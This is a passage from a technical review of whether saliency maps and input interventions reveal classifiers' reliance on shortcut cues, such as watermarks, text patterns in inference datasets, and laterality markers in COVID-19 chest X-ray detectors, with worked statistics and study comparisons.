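The shortcuts also differed in strength. In the zebra experiment, the watermark never appeared on a horse, so every marked picture showed a zebra. In the dog and cat photographs, a fifth of the cats had the mark as well. Finally, a ranking compares the watermark with other meaningful parts of the picture, and can change a lot when several parts have similar scores. Relative importance instead compares the watermark with an average that includes a lot of empty background.

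A good way to test these explanations would be to vary how often the watermark appears in the dog and cat photographs and score the same maps with and without their signs. The evidence so far suggests that training affects saliency maps, but often less than a cue's brightness and edges do. If the watermark is still bright in the maps after debiasing, that is very weak evidence that the network's reliance on it hasn't changed, though a consistent change in the maps across many pictures and several networks is some evidence that reliance has changed.

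### Cues with no location

Saliency maps are least suited to cues that cover the whole picture. Suppose a network uses the average brightness of a picture with 128 by 128 pixels. Each of the 16,384 pixels has the same tiny influence, so a plain gradient map is uniform and every region has a relative importance of 1, the value that normally means no emphasis.

If the network also uses a local feature, the brightness cue is almost invisible on the map. For example, if half of the importance is spread evenly over the picture and the other half falls on the ears, which cover 2% of it, a pixel on the ears receives 51 times as much importance as a pixel elsewhere. On a map whose colours run from the lowest to the highest score, the network seems to use only the ears, although brightness accounts for half of the importance.

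Blur is difficult for another reason. It is a relationship between neighbouring pixels, so no single pixel is blurred. A network could detect it from soft outlines, and its map would then highlight the edges of objects, where a viewer also expects to see legitimate evidence. This may be why Adebayo and colleagues found that maps did not reveal the blurred background even though it had a definite location.

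Saliency maps sometimes retain information about a cue spread over the whole picture. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier recognised networks that relied on noise of this kind 72% of the time on dSprites, less often than for the square or the stripe, and 99% of the time on 3dshapes. Measuring importance by colour channel, as in the lightness study, also isolates a global cue, but only if researchers already know which property to separate. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which hides the cue, cannot handle concepts such as lighting because there is no region to cover.

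A saliency map can also fail to show that a network relies on a cue when that cue is missing from the picture. Bacha and George put a red square on the sheep pictures in a training set of sheep and cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A Grad-CAM map for one of these mistakes mainly highlighted the sheep.

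## Testing the dependence by altering the input

A saliency map of a misclassified sheep can't highlight a red square that is missing from the picture, but pasting the square in shows whether the network's answer changes. Input interventions like this measure reliance directly and require only the network's output probabilities, with no attribution method.

### Changing the cue in each test picture

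A tester can insert the cue, remove it, or swap it for another version. Inserting is usually easiest because it requires only a copy of the cue. Removing a cue leaves a gap that the tester must fill with plausible background. Swapping keeps a cue in the image and changes only its version, as researchers have done with the left and right markers on chest X-rays.

The tester then runs the network on both versions of each picture and records whether the answer flips and how much the log-odds change. If $p_1$ is the probability of "dog" with the watermark and $p_0$ the probability without it, the change is

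$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Flips in the model's answer matter most in practice, but counting them misses any change too small to alter the answer. Changes in probability are misleading near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.98 to 0.998 is only 0.018 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds, slightly more than the log-odds change from 0.20 to 0.70.

The size of these changes can be judged against the training data. In the confounded dog-and-cat photographs, the presence of a watermark shifts the log-odds by 1.39 towards "dog", and its absence shifts them by 1.39 towards "cat". If a network uses the watermark exactly as much as those data justify, adding one should therefore change its log-odds by about 2.8. For the balanced set, the expected change is zero.

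The same cue can affect one network and not another. *SwordBench* (2026) stamped words such as "church" onto ImageNet photographs from ten classes. Some combinations of word and class caused a significant drop in accuracy, but the accuracy of DINOv2, an image model trained without text, did not drop. Its log-odds may still have changed by amounts too small to affect accuracy.

### Comparing the cue with random patches

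Almost any alteration changes a network's output slightly, so the tester should repeat the edit with patches of the same size and contrast in random places. A random patch may land on the animal's face, so a scrambled copy of the watermark in its usual position is another useful comparison.

The following numbers are invented. A tester adds the watermark to one unmarked cat photograph, then tries 20 random patches on the same photograph.

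| | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog", no watermark | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "dog", watermark | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Log-odds, no watermark | −1.39 | −2.20 |
| Log-odds, watermark | 0.80 | −1.82 |
| Change caused by the watermark | 2.19 | 0.38 |
| Changes caused by random patches | −0.5 to 0.7 | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| Answer | flips from "cat" to "dog" | stays "cat" |

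Before debiasing, the watermark had a larger effect than any of the 20 random patches, which would happen only 1 time in 21 if it were no different from a random patch. Its effect was also close to the 2.8 that the confounded data justify, so the old network clearly relied on the watermark for this picture. After debiasing, the watermark's effect was within the range of the random patches. Reliance fell by about 1.8, and any that remains is too small for this test to detect.

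For a whole test set, the tester can subtract each picture's average random-patch effect from its watermark effect, then average the differences over pictures and seeds. Reporting the average absolute change is also useful because opposite effects on different pictures can cancel out in the first average.

### Edits that look unnatural

Covering part of a picture removes information, but it also adds a shape that the network may never have seen. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) called the resulting errors "missingness bias". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces one of its examples, in which researchers blanked out pieces of a flatworm photograph. ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer whichever pieces they removed. With random pieces missing, it answered "crossword puzzle", which the masking pattern resembled. A vision transformer, which processes a picture as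 a set of patches, kept its answer or gave another reasonable one.

The errors can also favour one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan classifier that changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. Someone testing whether the network relied on a mark in one of those areas could easily mistake such a change for evidence that it did.

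To measure this bias, researchers compare how often the network chooses each class on complete and masked pictures. If $p_c$ is the share of complete pictures assigned to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of masked pictures, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The bias is zero when the network assigns each class to the same share of complete and masked scans. If it classifies half of the complete scans as healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.19.

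Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the network, by fitting a simple linear adjustment to its output scores so that its predictions on masked pictures match those on complete ones. This consistently reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables. In a test of reliance, however, masks that often cover the cue could cause the adjustment to cancel some of the cue's real effect. More realistic edits are safer when possible. For example, inserting a watermark that resembles those in the training data is probably more natural than blanking one out.

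### Testing every model on every version of the test set

The tester can also make several versions of the whole test set and run every network on each. The table below gives invented percentages of correct answers. It assumes that the confounded network answers from the watermark alone for 30% of pictures and recognises the animal with 90% accuracy in the rest.

| Training set | Watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | On half of each class | On none | On 20% of dogs, 80% of cats |
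|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 87 | 78 | 78 | 69 |
| Balanced | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Cue-free | 85 | 85 | 89 | 85 |

Testing each network only on pictures that matched its training data would give scores of 87%, 88% and 89%, which would not reveal the shortcut. Comparing scores across the rows does reveal it, because the confounded network loses 18 points when the watermark moves from dogs to cats. The cue-free network loses 4 points whenever watermarks appear, whichever class carries them, which suggests that watermarks are unfamiliar to it but that it has not linked them to a class. The AUROC figures from the 2026 watermark study came from the same kind of cross-test, without the reversed column.

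That column is the most revealing because the shortcut leads the network to the wrong answer. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) used an extreme version of this test for chest X-rays. During training, each of five diagnoses had its own symbol. About 81% of the X-rays carried the symbols for their correct diagnoses, 9% carried the wrong symbols, and 10% had none. In one test set, every X-ray that was positive for a diagnosis carried its symbol, and in another, every negative one did. A network that relied heavily on the symbols should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second.

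### Accuracy where the cue and the label disagree

When researchers can't edit the cue, they can sometimes use existing test examples in which it points to the wrong label, such as cats with watermarks and dogs without them. The confounded network in the invented table is right about 93% of the time when cue and label agree, but only 63% when they disagree. If they agree in 80% of the test set, overall accuracy is 87%, which hides most of the drop.

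In natural language inference, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Many models rely on shared words to predict that the hypothesis follows. The HANS test set includes pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" shares most of its words with "The judge thanked the lawyer" but does not imply it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the language model BERT scored 52% on HANS overall. BERT was right more than 97% of the time when the hypothesis followed, but only 1% to 10% of the time, depending on the type of sentence, when it did not.

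This comparison has two weaknesses. The disagreeing examples may be harder for another reason, such as poor lighting. They are also often scarce, which makes the measured accuracy imprecise. With 50 such pictures and an accuracy of 63%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

An external test set can supply more of these examples, but only if it doesn't share the shortcut. If two hospitals both use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a network that recognises the scanner will do well at both. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly point out that comparing text datasets cannot expose a pattern that all of them contain, and that datasets labelled under similar instructions often share such patterns. The tester should therefore check whether the cue also predicts the label in the external set before trusting the score. A low external score is also ambiguous, because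 a new hospital's patients and equipment may differ in many other ways.

### UNMASK: screening, then editing

UNMASK, published in August 2026, combines several of these tests for text classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on MNLI, a large collection of inference examples. They gave the language model GPT-4o batches of examples without their labels, and it proposed 625 surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation". It also wrote short code to check any text for each pattern. The researchers kept ten patterns after removing duplicates and testing which ones predicted a label.

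They first screened the patterns using examples where the pattern suggested the wrong label. For example, if negation usually accompanies "contradiction", a model that relies on negation should choose "contradiction" too often for negated sentences with other labels. All ten patterns passed this screen on both models.

GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label. Code checked that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked the label. A pattern counted as verified if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points, with $p<0.01$. Nine of the ten patterns were verified on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same results for all three seeds. Someone using only the screen would therefore have concluded that RoBERTa relied on four patterns that the edits did not confirm.

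For BERT, removing an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 8. The pattern that failed on both models, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had the strongest association with its label of all ten. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as a sign that a strong association does not guarantee reliance. That may be true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7 points, nearly as much as removing negation did, and the test had only 27 pairs of sentences, so BERT may well use it.

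The rewrites are another source of error. In a human check of 50 accepted MNLI rewrites, 45 kept the correct label. If the other 10% changed the meaning, even a perfect model's average probability for the old label could fall by up to 10 percentage points, and most of the measured effects were between 7 and 15 points. The true error is probably much smaller, because the five failures were borderline and, for three patterns, the same rewrites changed RoBERTa's output by less than 3 points. Still, the test compares each change with zero, and it would be safer to use the effect of an irrelevant rewrite of similar length as the baseline.

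On film and product-style sentiment tasks, verification should find nothing, since words such as "excellent" are genuine evidence of a good review. 

Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 such word patterns on two collections of film reviews, and none met the standard, with an average change of less than 1 point. This is a useful check that the method doesn't flag everything. However, the rewritten reviews had to express the same opinion, so other words probably made up for the missing ones.

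A third task, detecting toxic comments, shows two limits of the method. Several patterns often occurred in the same comment, and GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured change can overstate the effect of any one of them. All ten patterns passed when removed together, but one failed on BERT when removed alone. The largest effect, about 67 points, came from derogatory words such as "idiot". These words are part of what makes a comment toxic, so showing that a model depends on a cue doesn't establish that the cue is a shortcut.

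The researchers also repeated the edits after debiasing BERT. Three versions of retraining on examples balanced for the verified patterns reduced the average change caused by the edits by 60% to 62%. A fourth method, which trains the model alongside a deliberately biased one, reduced it by 52%, with much more variation between seeds. More than a third of the measured reliance remained in every case.

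### Using maps to choose where to intervene

If nobody knows where the cue is, researchers can use a saliency map to choose what to edit. Achara and colleagues tested this in their August 2026 study of shortcut groups, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on each of five datasets. They divided every picture into 256 squares and covered 32, choosing the squares most linked to the shortcut, those most linked to the task, or random ones. They measured the effect on overall accuracy and on the gap between the best and worst groups, such as women with and without a disease.

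For ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, covering the squares that the group-level maps linked to the shortcut narrowed the gap by 5.9 points, but covering random squares narrowed it by 5.7. The random squares were an essential comparison, because without them the first result would have looked like a success. The vision transformer gave a clearer result. Covering the shortcut squares narrowed the gap by 7.3 points, while covering random ones widened it by 23.

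In some cases, random masking also lowered accuracy more when the squares were smaller. ResNet-50's accuracy on tissue images fell by about 6 points with the 256-square grid and 24 points with a 3,136-square grid. Many small holes probably look less like tissue than a few larger ones, so some of the measured effect comes from the mask itself.

To avoid holes in the picture, the researchers also changed the networks' internal features. At each location, they multiplied the features by

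$$\gamma=(1-S)(1+T),$$

where $S$ and $T$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly the maps link that location to the shortcut and to the task. Features at a pure shortcut location disappear, and those at a pure task location double.

With group-level maps, this narrowed the average gap in all ten combinations of dataset and network, by 0.1 to 12.8 points, and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.7 points. Suppressing the shortcut alone gives the best comparison with chance. For the vision transformer on chest X-rays, suppression guided by each image's own map narrowed the gap by 12.7 points, while shuffled maps left it unchanged. On the tissue and skin datasets, suppression alone changed the gap by less than 2 points in either direction. The confound there was the medical centre or the source collection, which can affect colour and texture throughout an image.

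Internal edits can also fail because they come too late. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out that a map may keep highlighting a cue's location after that location is no longer enough to control the prediction, because the cue has already affected later computation. If suppressing a location inside the network has no effect, the tester should also edit the original picture.

### When the map and the intervention disagree

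Comparing maps and interventions before and after debiasing gives four possible combinations:

| Emphasis on the cue in the map | Response of the output to the cue | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The network relies on the cue less |
| Unchanged | Falls | The network relies on the cue less, but the map responds to its appearance or to its use as a suppressor |
| Falls | Unchanged | The network still relies on the cue, and the map fails to show it |
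| Unchanged | Unchanged | The debiasing failed, or the network never relied on the cue |

Even when both measures fall, the network may have switched to another shortcut, which neither would detect because both concern the old cue. If neither changes, the interpretation depends on the values before debiasing. If altering the cue produced a large response both before and after, debiasing failed, but if the response was no larger than for a random patch, there was probably no dependence to remove.

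When the two conflict, the intervention should normally decide. Reliance is defined as the change in output when only the cue changes, so a good edit measures it, while a map only estimates it. The estimate can miss large differences, as Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, found when they added noise either to the main object or to the background. If $p_b$ is the probability of the correct class with a noisy background, $p_f$ the probability with a noisy object, and $\bar p$ their average, the score for one picture is

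$$\frac{p_b-p_f}{2\min(\bar p,\,1-\bar p)} .$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the background matters more than the object. For example, it is −0.33 when $p_b=0.6$ and $p_f=0.8$. Moayeri and colleagues ran about 350,000 trials for each model and found large differences between models. The average overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the objects' outlines was similar across models, so the maps alone would not have revealed those differences. Noise is an unnatural edit too, so the scores partly reflect how well each model copes with noise in general.

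Achara and colleagues' experiment suggests that clearing a map of the shortcut can also leave much of the problem in place. They repeated the internal edits five times on the vision transformer, recalculating the maps each time. For birds on land and water backgrounds, the average similarity to the shortcut fell to about zero. The gap between groups narrowed from 42 points to 24, but a network trained on balanced data had a gap of 6. The remaining gap may have other causes too. In practice, though, the balanced network seems a better choice than the edited one, and the method requires it anyway to calculate the maps.

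Sometimes the map deserves more weight than the result of an edit. Suppose a network labels an image "dog" if it contains either a watermark or a photographer's white border, and the two usually appear together. Removing only the watermark leaves the label unchanged because the border is still there, although a map might highlight both. A better test removes each cue alone and then both together. The result also isn't enough to reject a map if random patches change the output as much as the edit does, because the test is then too noisy to detect the cue's effect.

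Neither measure can establish whether a model depends on a cue that has no clear location and that testers cannot change on its own, such as a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. Testers then have to compare accuracy across groups, preferably on new data in which sex and disease are unrelated, although this would not show how much of any gap comes from the cue itself.

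## A worked case: detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, many research groups trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and several reported nearly perfect results. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that networks trained this way relied heavily on shortcuts. The preprint compared two training sets. The later version in DeGrave's thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), adds a third, much less confounded set and examines how better data affects both accuracy and saliency maps.

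Few large collections held X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospital, so researchers often took positive images from one place and negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) detected significant bias in some public collections of this kind and warned that published results might be too optimistic.

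### Three training sets

Dataset I is modeled on the data used in six earlier studies. Its positive images come from GitHub-COVID, a repository of X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and its negative images come from one American hospital. In Dataset II, both classes come from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negatives come from a single hospital and the positives come from several hospitals in a different period. Dataset III has the same positives as Dataset II, but its negatives come from the same hospitals and period as the positives.

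| | Dataset I | Dataset II | Dataset III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the COVID-19 source | 408 | 1,596 | 1,596 |
| Images from the negative source | 112,120 | 96,270 | 3,086 |
| AUROC on new images from the same sources | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.79 |
| AUROC on the external test set | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The networks trained on Dataset I were tested externally on Dataset II, and vice versa. Each figure is an average over five networks. At new hospitals, performance above 0.5 fell by about half for the Dataset I networks and by about 60% for the Dataset II networks.

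The failure of Dataset II surprised the team, who had expected data from one region to contain fewer shortcuts. One likely cause is the direction of the X-ray beam. Hospitals use the anteroposterior (AP) view, in which the beam enters from the front, for patients too ill to get into the standard position. AP views make up 58.1% of the positive images in Dataset II but only 4.7% of the negatives, so an AP view shifts the log-odds towards COVID-19 by ln(58.1/4.7), about 2.5. In Dataset I, AP views are less common in the COVID-19 source (26%) than in the negative source (40%), so an AP view shifts the log-odds by about 0.4 the other way. A network that learned this shortcut from Dataset II would therefore do worse on Dataset I.

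The type of network made little difference. The team tried several designs, including some built for COVID-19, and even a logistic regression on ready-made image features showed the gap. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes later tests on four large X-ray collections in which no design was consistently robust to a change of source. Different definitions of the disease don't explain the gap either. When DeGrave's team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, the external AUROC of the Dataset II networks was still only 0.74.

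Networks trained on Dataset III did better on the external test than those trained on Dataset II, with about a twentieth as many images. The difference had a p-value of 0.016, which with five networks on each side corresponds to the Dataset III network scoring higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairings. On their own test images, the Dataset III networks had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.995 for Dataset II, but only the 0.79 accurately predicted performance on images from elsewhere. The Henry Ford X-rays, collected in the same way, gave a similar AUROC.

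Positive images make up 34% of Dataset III and only 1.6% of Dataset II, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of confounding. The external test set is also Dataset I, the most confounded of the three, and some shortcuts still work there and can raise the external score. Men are more common among the positive cases in both Datasets I and II, and networks trained to recognise a patient's sex did so almost perfectly at new hospitals. Body position also differs between the classes in a similar way in both datasets.

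### What the maps highlighted

The team made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, which works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines. The baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from each network's training data.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 would appear. Many highlighted laterality markers, the letters or tokens that distinguish the patient's left from right. Others emphasised the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, or arrows on images from scientific papers. The team checked 100 random X-rays from each of the first two datasets for highlighted markers. Earlier groups had typically published one to three maps and noticed no shortcuts, but that is too few maps to rule shortcuts out. If a shortcut shows up in 30% of a network's maps, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will appear in none of three random maps.

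A marker highlighted on a saliency map is weak evidence by itself, since markers also stand out visually. The team therefore trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators that make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. On the altered images, the diagnostic networks' AUROC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14. So the alterations included most of what the networks used, although this test can't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs.

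### Swapping the markers

Exchanging the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray changed the model's output for both. The positive image's log-odds of COVID-19 fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but its probability stayed above 98%. The negative image's log-odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised its probability from about one in a million to just under one half. With a cut-off of one half, neither classification changed.

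For comparison, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Shoulder position also affected the score. Shoulders tend to sit higher in the positive images of these datasets, and copying a negative patient's shoulders into the top corners of the image raised the log-odds by about 6.5, and by 5.4 in a second X-ray.

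The team then repeated the marker swap on 20 random X-rays with markers, and the shoulder edit on 20 random negative ones. In every case the edit had a larger effect than the average of 1,000 random patches. This standard is easier to meet than the one for single images, because patches that raise the score partly cancel those that lower it. Still, 20 out of 20 is unlikely to be chance, and the two single-image tests had already met the harder standard. The networks clearly relied on markers and shoulder position, as the maps had suggested.

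### Cropping the markers away

Since markers usually lie near the edge, the team cropped every X-ray to its central 75% and retrained the networks. External performance did not improve significantly for either Dataset I (p = 0.46) or Dataset II (p = 0.60).

DeGrave suggests that the images contain many redundant shortcuts, so a network that loses one can learn another. Candidates include lung size relative to the picture, the shadows of the shoulder blades, heart size, and overall brightness or texture. If two cues each identify the source perfectly, deleting one leaves the label just as predictable. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* found a similar substitution in photographs.

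The thesis presents this explanation as a conjecture, and other explanations are possible. With five networks per group, the comparison could detect only a fairly large improvement. Cropping may also have removed useful parts of the lungs, cancelling out a gain. The team reports no direct test of whether moving the shoulders had a larger effect after cropping removed the markers.

Later work at least shows that plenty of other cues were available. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four public collections, including the ones that supplied the negatives of Datasets I and II. They gave all the images the same file format and size, then trained networks to name the source. The best network achieved the following F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

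| What the network saw | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| A tight crop around the lungs, with the top corners blacked out | 99.3% |
| Only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels | 99.0% |
| Only the outlines of the organs | 88.6% |

Guessing would give about 25%, so the source would still be easy to recognise even after cropping to the lungs and heart. The outlines are harder to interpret, because another network drew them and may draw them slightly differently on images that were processed differently. Dack and Dai's networks also had to identify the source, so their results show that information about the source is available, but not that a diagnostic network uses it.

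### Comparing the maps of Datasets II and III

DeGrave's thesis also examines whether better data changed the saliency maps as well as the accuracy. A supplementary figure compares maps from networks trained on Datasets II and III for 21 random COVID-positive X-rays. The team ticked an image if the Dataset III map seemed to show less dependence on shortcuts, with more emphasis on the lungs and less on the edges. They ticked 19 and marked the other two as worse. In one of those, importance had moved to a gas bubble in the stomach, and in the other to a medical device.

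Nineteen out of 21 is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 99%. This is how often the maps looked better to the people who had made them, not how often the network stopped using shortcuts. An image could count as improved even if a lot of importance remained on a marker, and according to the thesis, the Dataset III maps still showed some attention to shortcuts. The team also gave no relevance fractions, so the size of a typical improvement is unknown.

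The choice of images limits the result further. All 21 were positive, so they don't show how the maps changed for healthy patients. Some may also have been training images, since the caption doesn't specify that they came from the test set and about 90% of the positive images were used for training.

The two sets of maps also had different baselines, each taken from the negative images its network was trained on. As with Integrated Gradients, pixels that resemble the baseline receive little importance. In Dataset III, the negatives have similar markers in similar places to the positives, so a marker could look fainter in the maps even if the network relied on it just as much. The team compared two sets of baselines on three X-rays and found similar maps, but neither set came from Dataset III.

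The thesis reports no marker swaps for the Dataset III networks, although swaps would have directly measured how much the networks still relied on the markers. The improved external AUROC is therefore the best evidence that the new data helped. The saliency maps support this conclusion, but they can't show how much reliance remained.

### When the sources trade places

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) devised a harsher test in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*. They used BIMCV, the Valencian databank behind Dataset III, and COVIDx, the public collection in which Zhang and colleagues' detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts. They also made two mixed sets, each combining the positives from one collection with the negatives from the other. The table gives the range over four networks. Precision is the share of positive predictions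 that are correct, and recall is the share of COVID-19 cases that the network finds.

| Training set | Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV | BIMCV | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 |
| BIMCV | COVIDx | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
| COVIDx | COVIDx | 0.96–0.98 | 0.77–0.87 |
| COVIDx | BIMCV | 0.56–0.61 | 0.44–0.55 |
| COVIDx positives, BIMCV negatives | Same sources | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84–0.94 |
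| COVIDx positives, BIMCV negatives | Sources reversed | 0.10–0.32 | 0.04–0.08 |
| BIMCV positives, COVIDx negatives | Same sources | 0.94–0.98 | 0.98–1.00 |
| BIMCV positives, COVIDx negatives | Sources reversed | 0.30–0.44 | 0.42–0.80 |

When BIMCV had supplied the negatives in training, the networks missed at least 92% of the COVID-19 cases from BIMCV. When it had supplied the positives, they labeled about 95% or more of the BIMCV negatives as positive, an estimate derived from precision, recall and the 300 X-rays per class in each test set. Recall was still 0.42 or more, but recall doesn't count false positives. Either way, the networks nearly always gave a BIMCV image the label that BIMCV images had carried in training.

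The COVIDx images gave less uniform results, probably because COVIDx combines six collections. Its negatives come from one and its positives from the other five, so a network that has learned to recognise the negative collection won't necessarily respond to the other five in the same way.

Next, Dhont and colleagues blacked out everything except the lungs before training and testing. Precision on COVIDx stayed between 0.95 and 0.98, but results on BIMCV were still much worse. The bias therefore did not require markers outside the lungs. The researchers attribute it to differences in contrast, noise and overall brightness. The shape of the lung mask may also have contributed.

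Their saliency maps would have been a poor guide to any of this. The most important regions often lay outside the lungs, both for the networks trained on COVIDx and for those trained on BIMCV, although only the BIMCV networks performed consistently on the other collection. Networks with similar scores also highlighted quite different regions. These findings can be reconciled with the 19 ticks for Dataset III, whose images came from the same databank, because DeGrave's team asked whether a map was better than its predecessor, and a map can improve while still giving most importance to the wrong regions. The two research teams also used different attribution methods.

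### Whole images and lungs alone

Some studies do recommend cropping. *Machine-Learning-Enabled Diagnostics with Improved Visualization of Disease Lesions in Chest X-ray Images* reports its best accuracy, 96.44%, for a network trained on balanced data and images cropped to the lungs. But the COVIDx figures show that high accuracy alone doesn't prove the shortcuts are gone. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* calls segmentation essential, but its authors believed that bias from the source databases still slightly influenced their model.

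A larger comparison found no overall benefit. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, trained ten models on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospital centres. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 on test images from the same national database and from 0.65 to 0.78 at a hospital trust in Leeds that had supplied no training data. As with Dataset III, the scores were modest but did not drop at a new hospital. They were lower in Spain, at 0.59 to 0.71, although the definition of a COVID-19 case was also different there.

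The researchers retrained the three best models on images cropped to a box around the lungs. The retrained models did slightly worse in Leeds, but two of the three did slightly better in Spain. Before cropping, saliency maps of the best model had highlighted wires, tubes and annotations as well as the lungs. Cropping removed many annotations, but medical devices inside the box remained, and the new maps still highlighted them. The best model's error rate on patients with other kinds of pneumonia rose from 0.40 to 0.51.

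Harkness and colleagues suggest that the cropped models did worse because they had lost useful shortcuts, but the models may also have lost legitimate context. The remaining data were still confounded, since 83% of the positive training images were AP views, compared with 65% of the negatives. The best model gave more false alarms on AP views, and its cropped version gave still more. Some of these false alarms may reflect other illnesses, since patients who need an AP view are often sicker.

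Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested the lungs and their surroundings separately. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, which supplied the negatives of Dataset II, and trained networks to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Networks trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. This suggests that the networks used shortcuts, but the lung-only images may also have been too unfamiliar to them. The internal features of a whole-image network had a similarity of 0.90 between whole images and those without lungs, but only 0.76 between whole images and those with only the lungs.

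Other networks in the study were trained only on images without lungs, so unfamiliarity with such images can't explain their results. Even with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out, they reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 on every condition. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view scored between 0.60 and 0.77. When a radiology resident looked at a sample of images without lungs, he found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. The surroundings contain a lot of predictive information that a doctor would not use, though this doesn't establish how much of it a network trained on whole images relies on.

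Training on the lungs alone did not solve the problem. On an American collection, networks trained this way scored between 0.53 and 0.60, while networks trained on whole images scored between 0.56 and 0.72 and did better on four of the five conditions. The saliency maps were useful for some cues but not others. They showed that a network used pacemakers to detect an enlarged heart, an easily understood cue, but they also highlighted areas at the edge of the image for no reason that Sourget and colleagues could see.

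### Maps inside the lungs

Saliency maps often highlight areas outside the lungs, and one response is to train the network to focus inside them. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) leaves the X-rays unchanged and adds a penalty when a map places more importance outside the lungs than inside. A second penalty discourages excessive dependence on shape, texture or brightness alone. On a COVID-19 collection from many sources, the F1 score of a DenseNet-121 rose from 0.899 to 0.931, and the share of importance inside the lungs rose from 90% to 94%.

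The first penalty may have contributed little, since it applies only when more than half of the importance lies outside the lungs, and the ordinary network's average was already well below that. More importantly, once training has pushed a map into the lungs, the map is no longer independent evidence that the shortcut has gone. A network can recognise the source of an X-ray from lung and heart tissue, so it can still use the source when its map places most of the importance in the lungs. Batchuluun and colleagues tested on only one collection, so it is unclear whether their networks would do better at a new hospital.

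In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) examined whether an individual answer is more trustworthy when its saliency map centres on the chest. They trained two networks on the American collection from Dataset I and tested them on findings such as fluid and an enlarged heart, using X-rays from that collection, Stanford and Hanoi. They scored each map by the relative importance of the chest region.

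For the DenseNet-121, correct and false positive answers had almost the same map scores. The chance that a random correct answer scored higher than a random false one was 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence separated them better at every site, with values of 0.61 to 0.69. Combining the two measures did not help, because the relation between maps and errors differed between sites. After the researchers adjusted for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital and fewer in Hanoi. Adding the map score to an error detector tuned at the original hospital therefore made the detector worse in Hanoi.

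Chapagai and colleagues tested for wrong answers rather than shortcuts, and a network can use a shortcut and still be right. But their result weakens the case for treating emphasis on the lungs as a sign of quality in itself. The maps did depend on the networks, since resetting a network's final layer to random values changed its maps almost completely.

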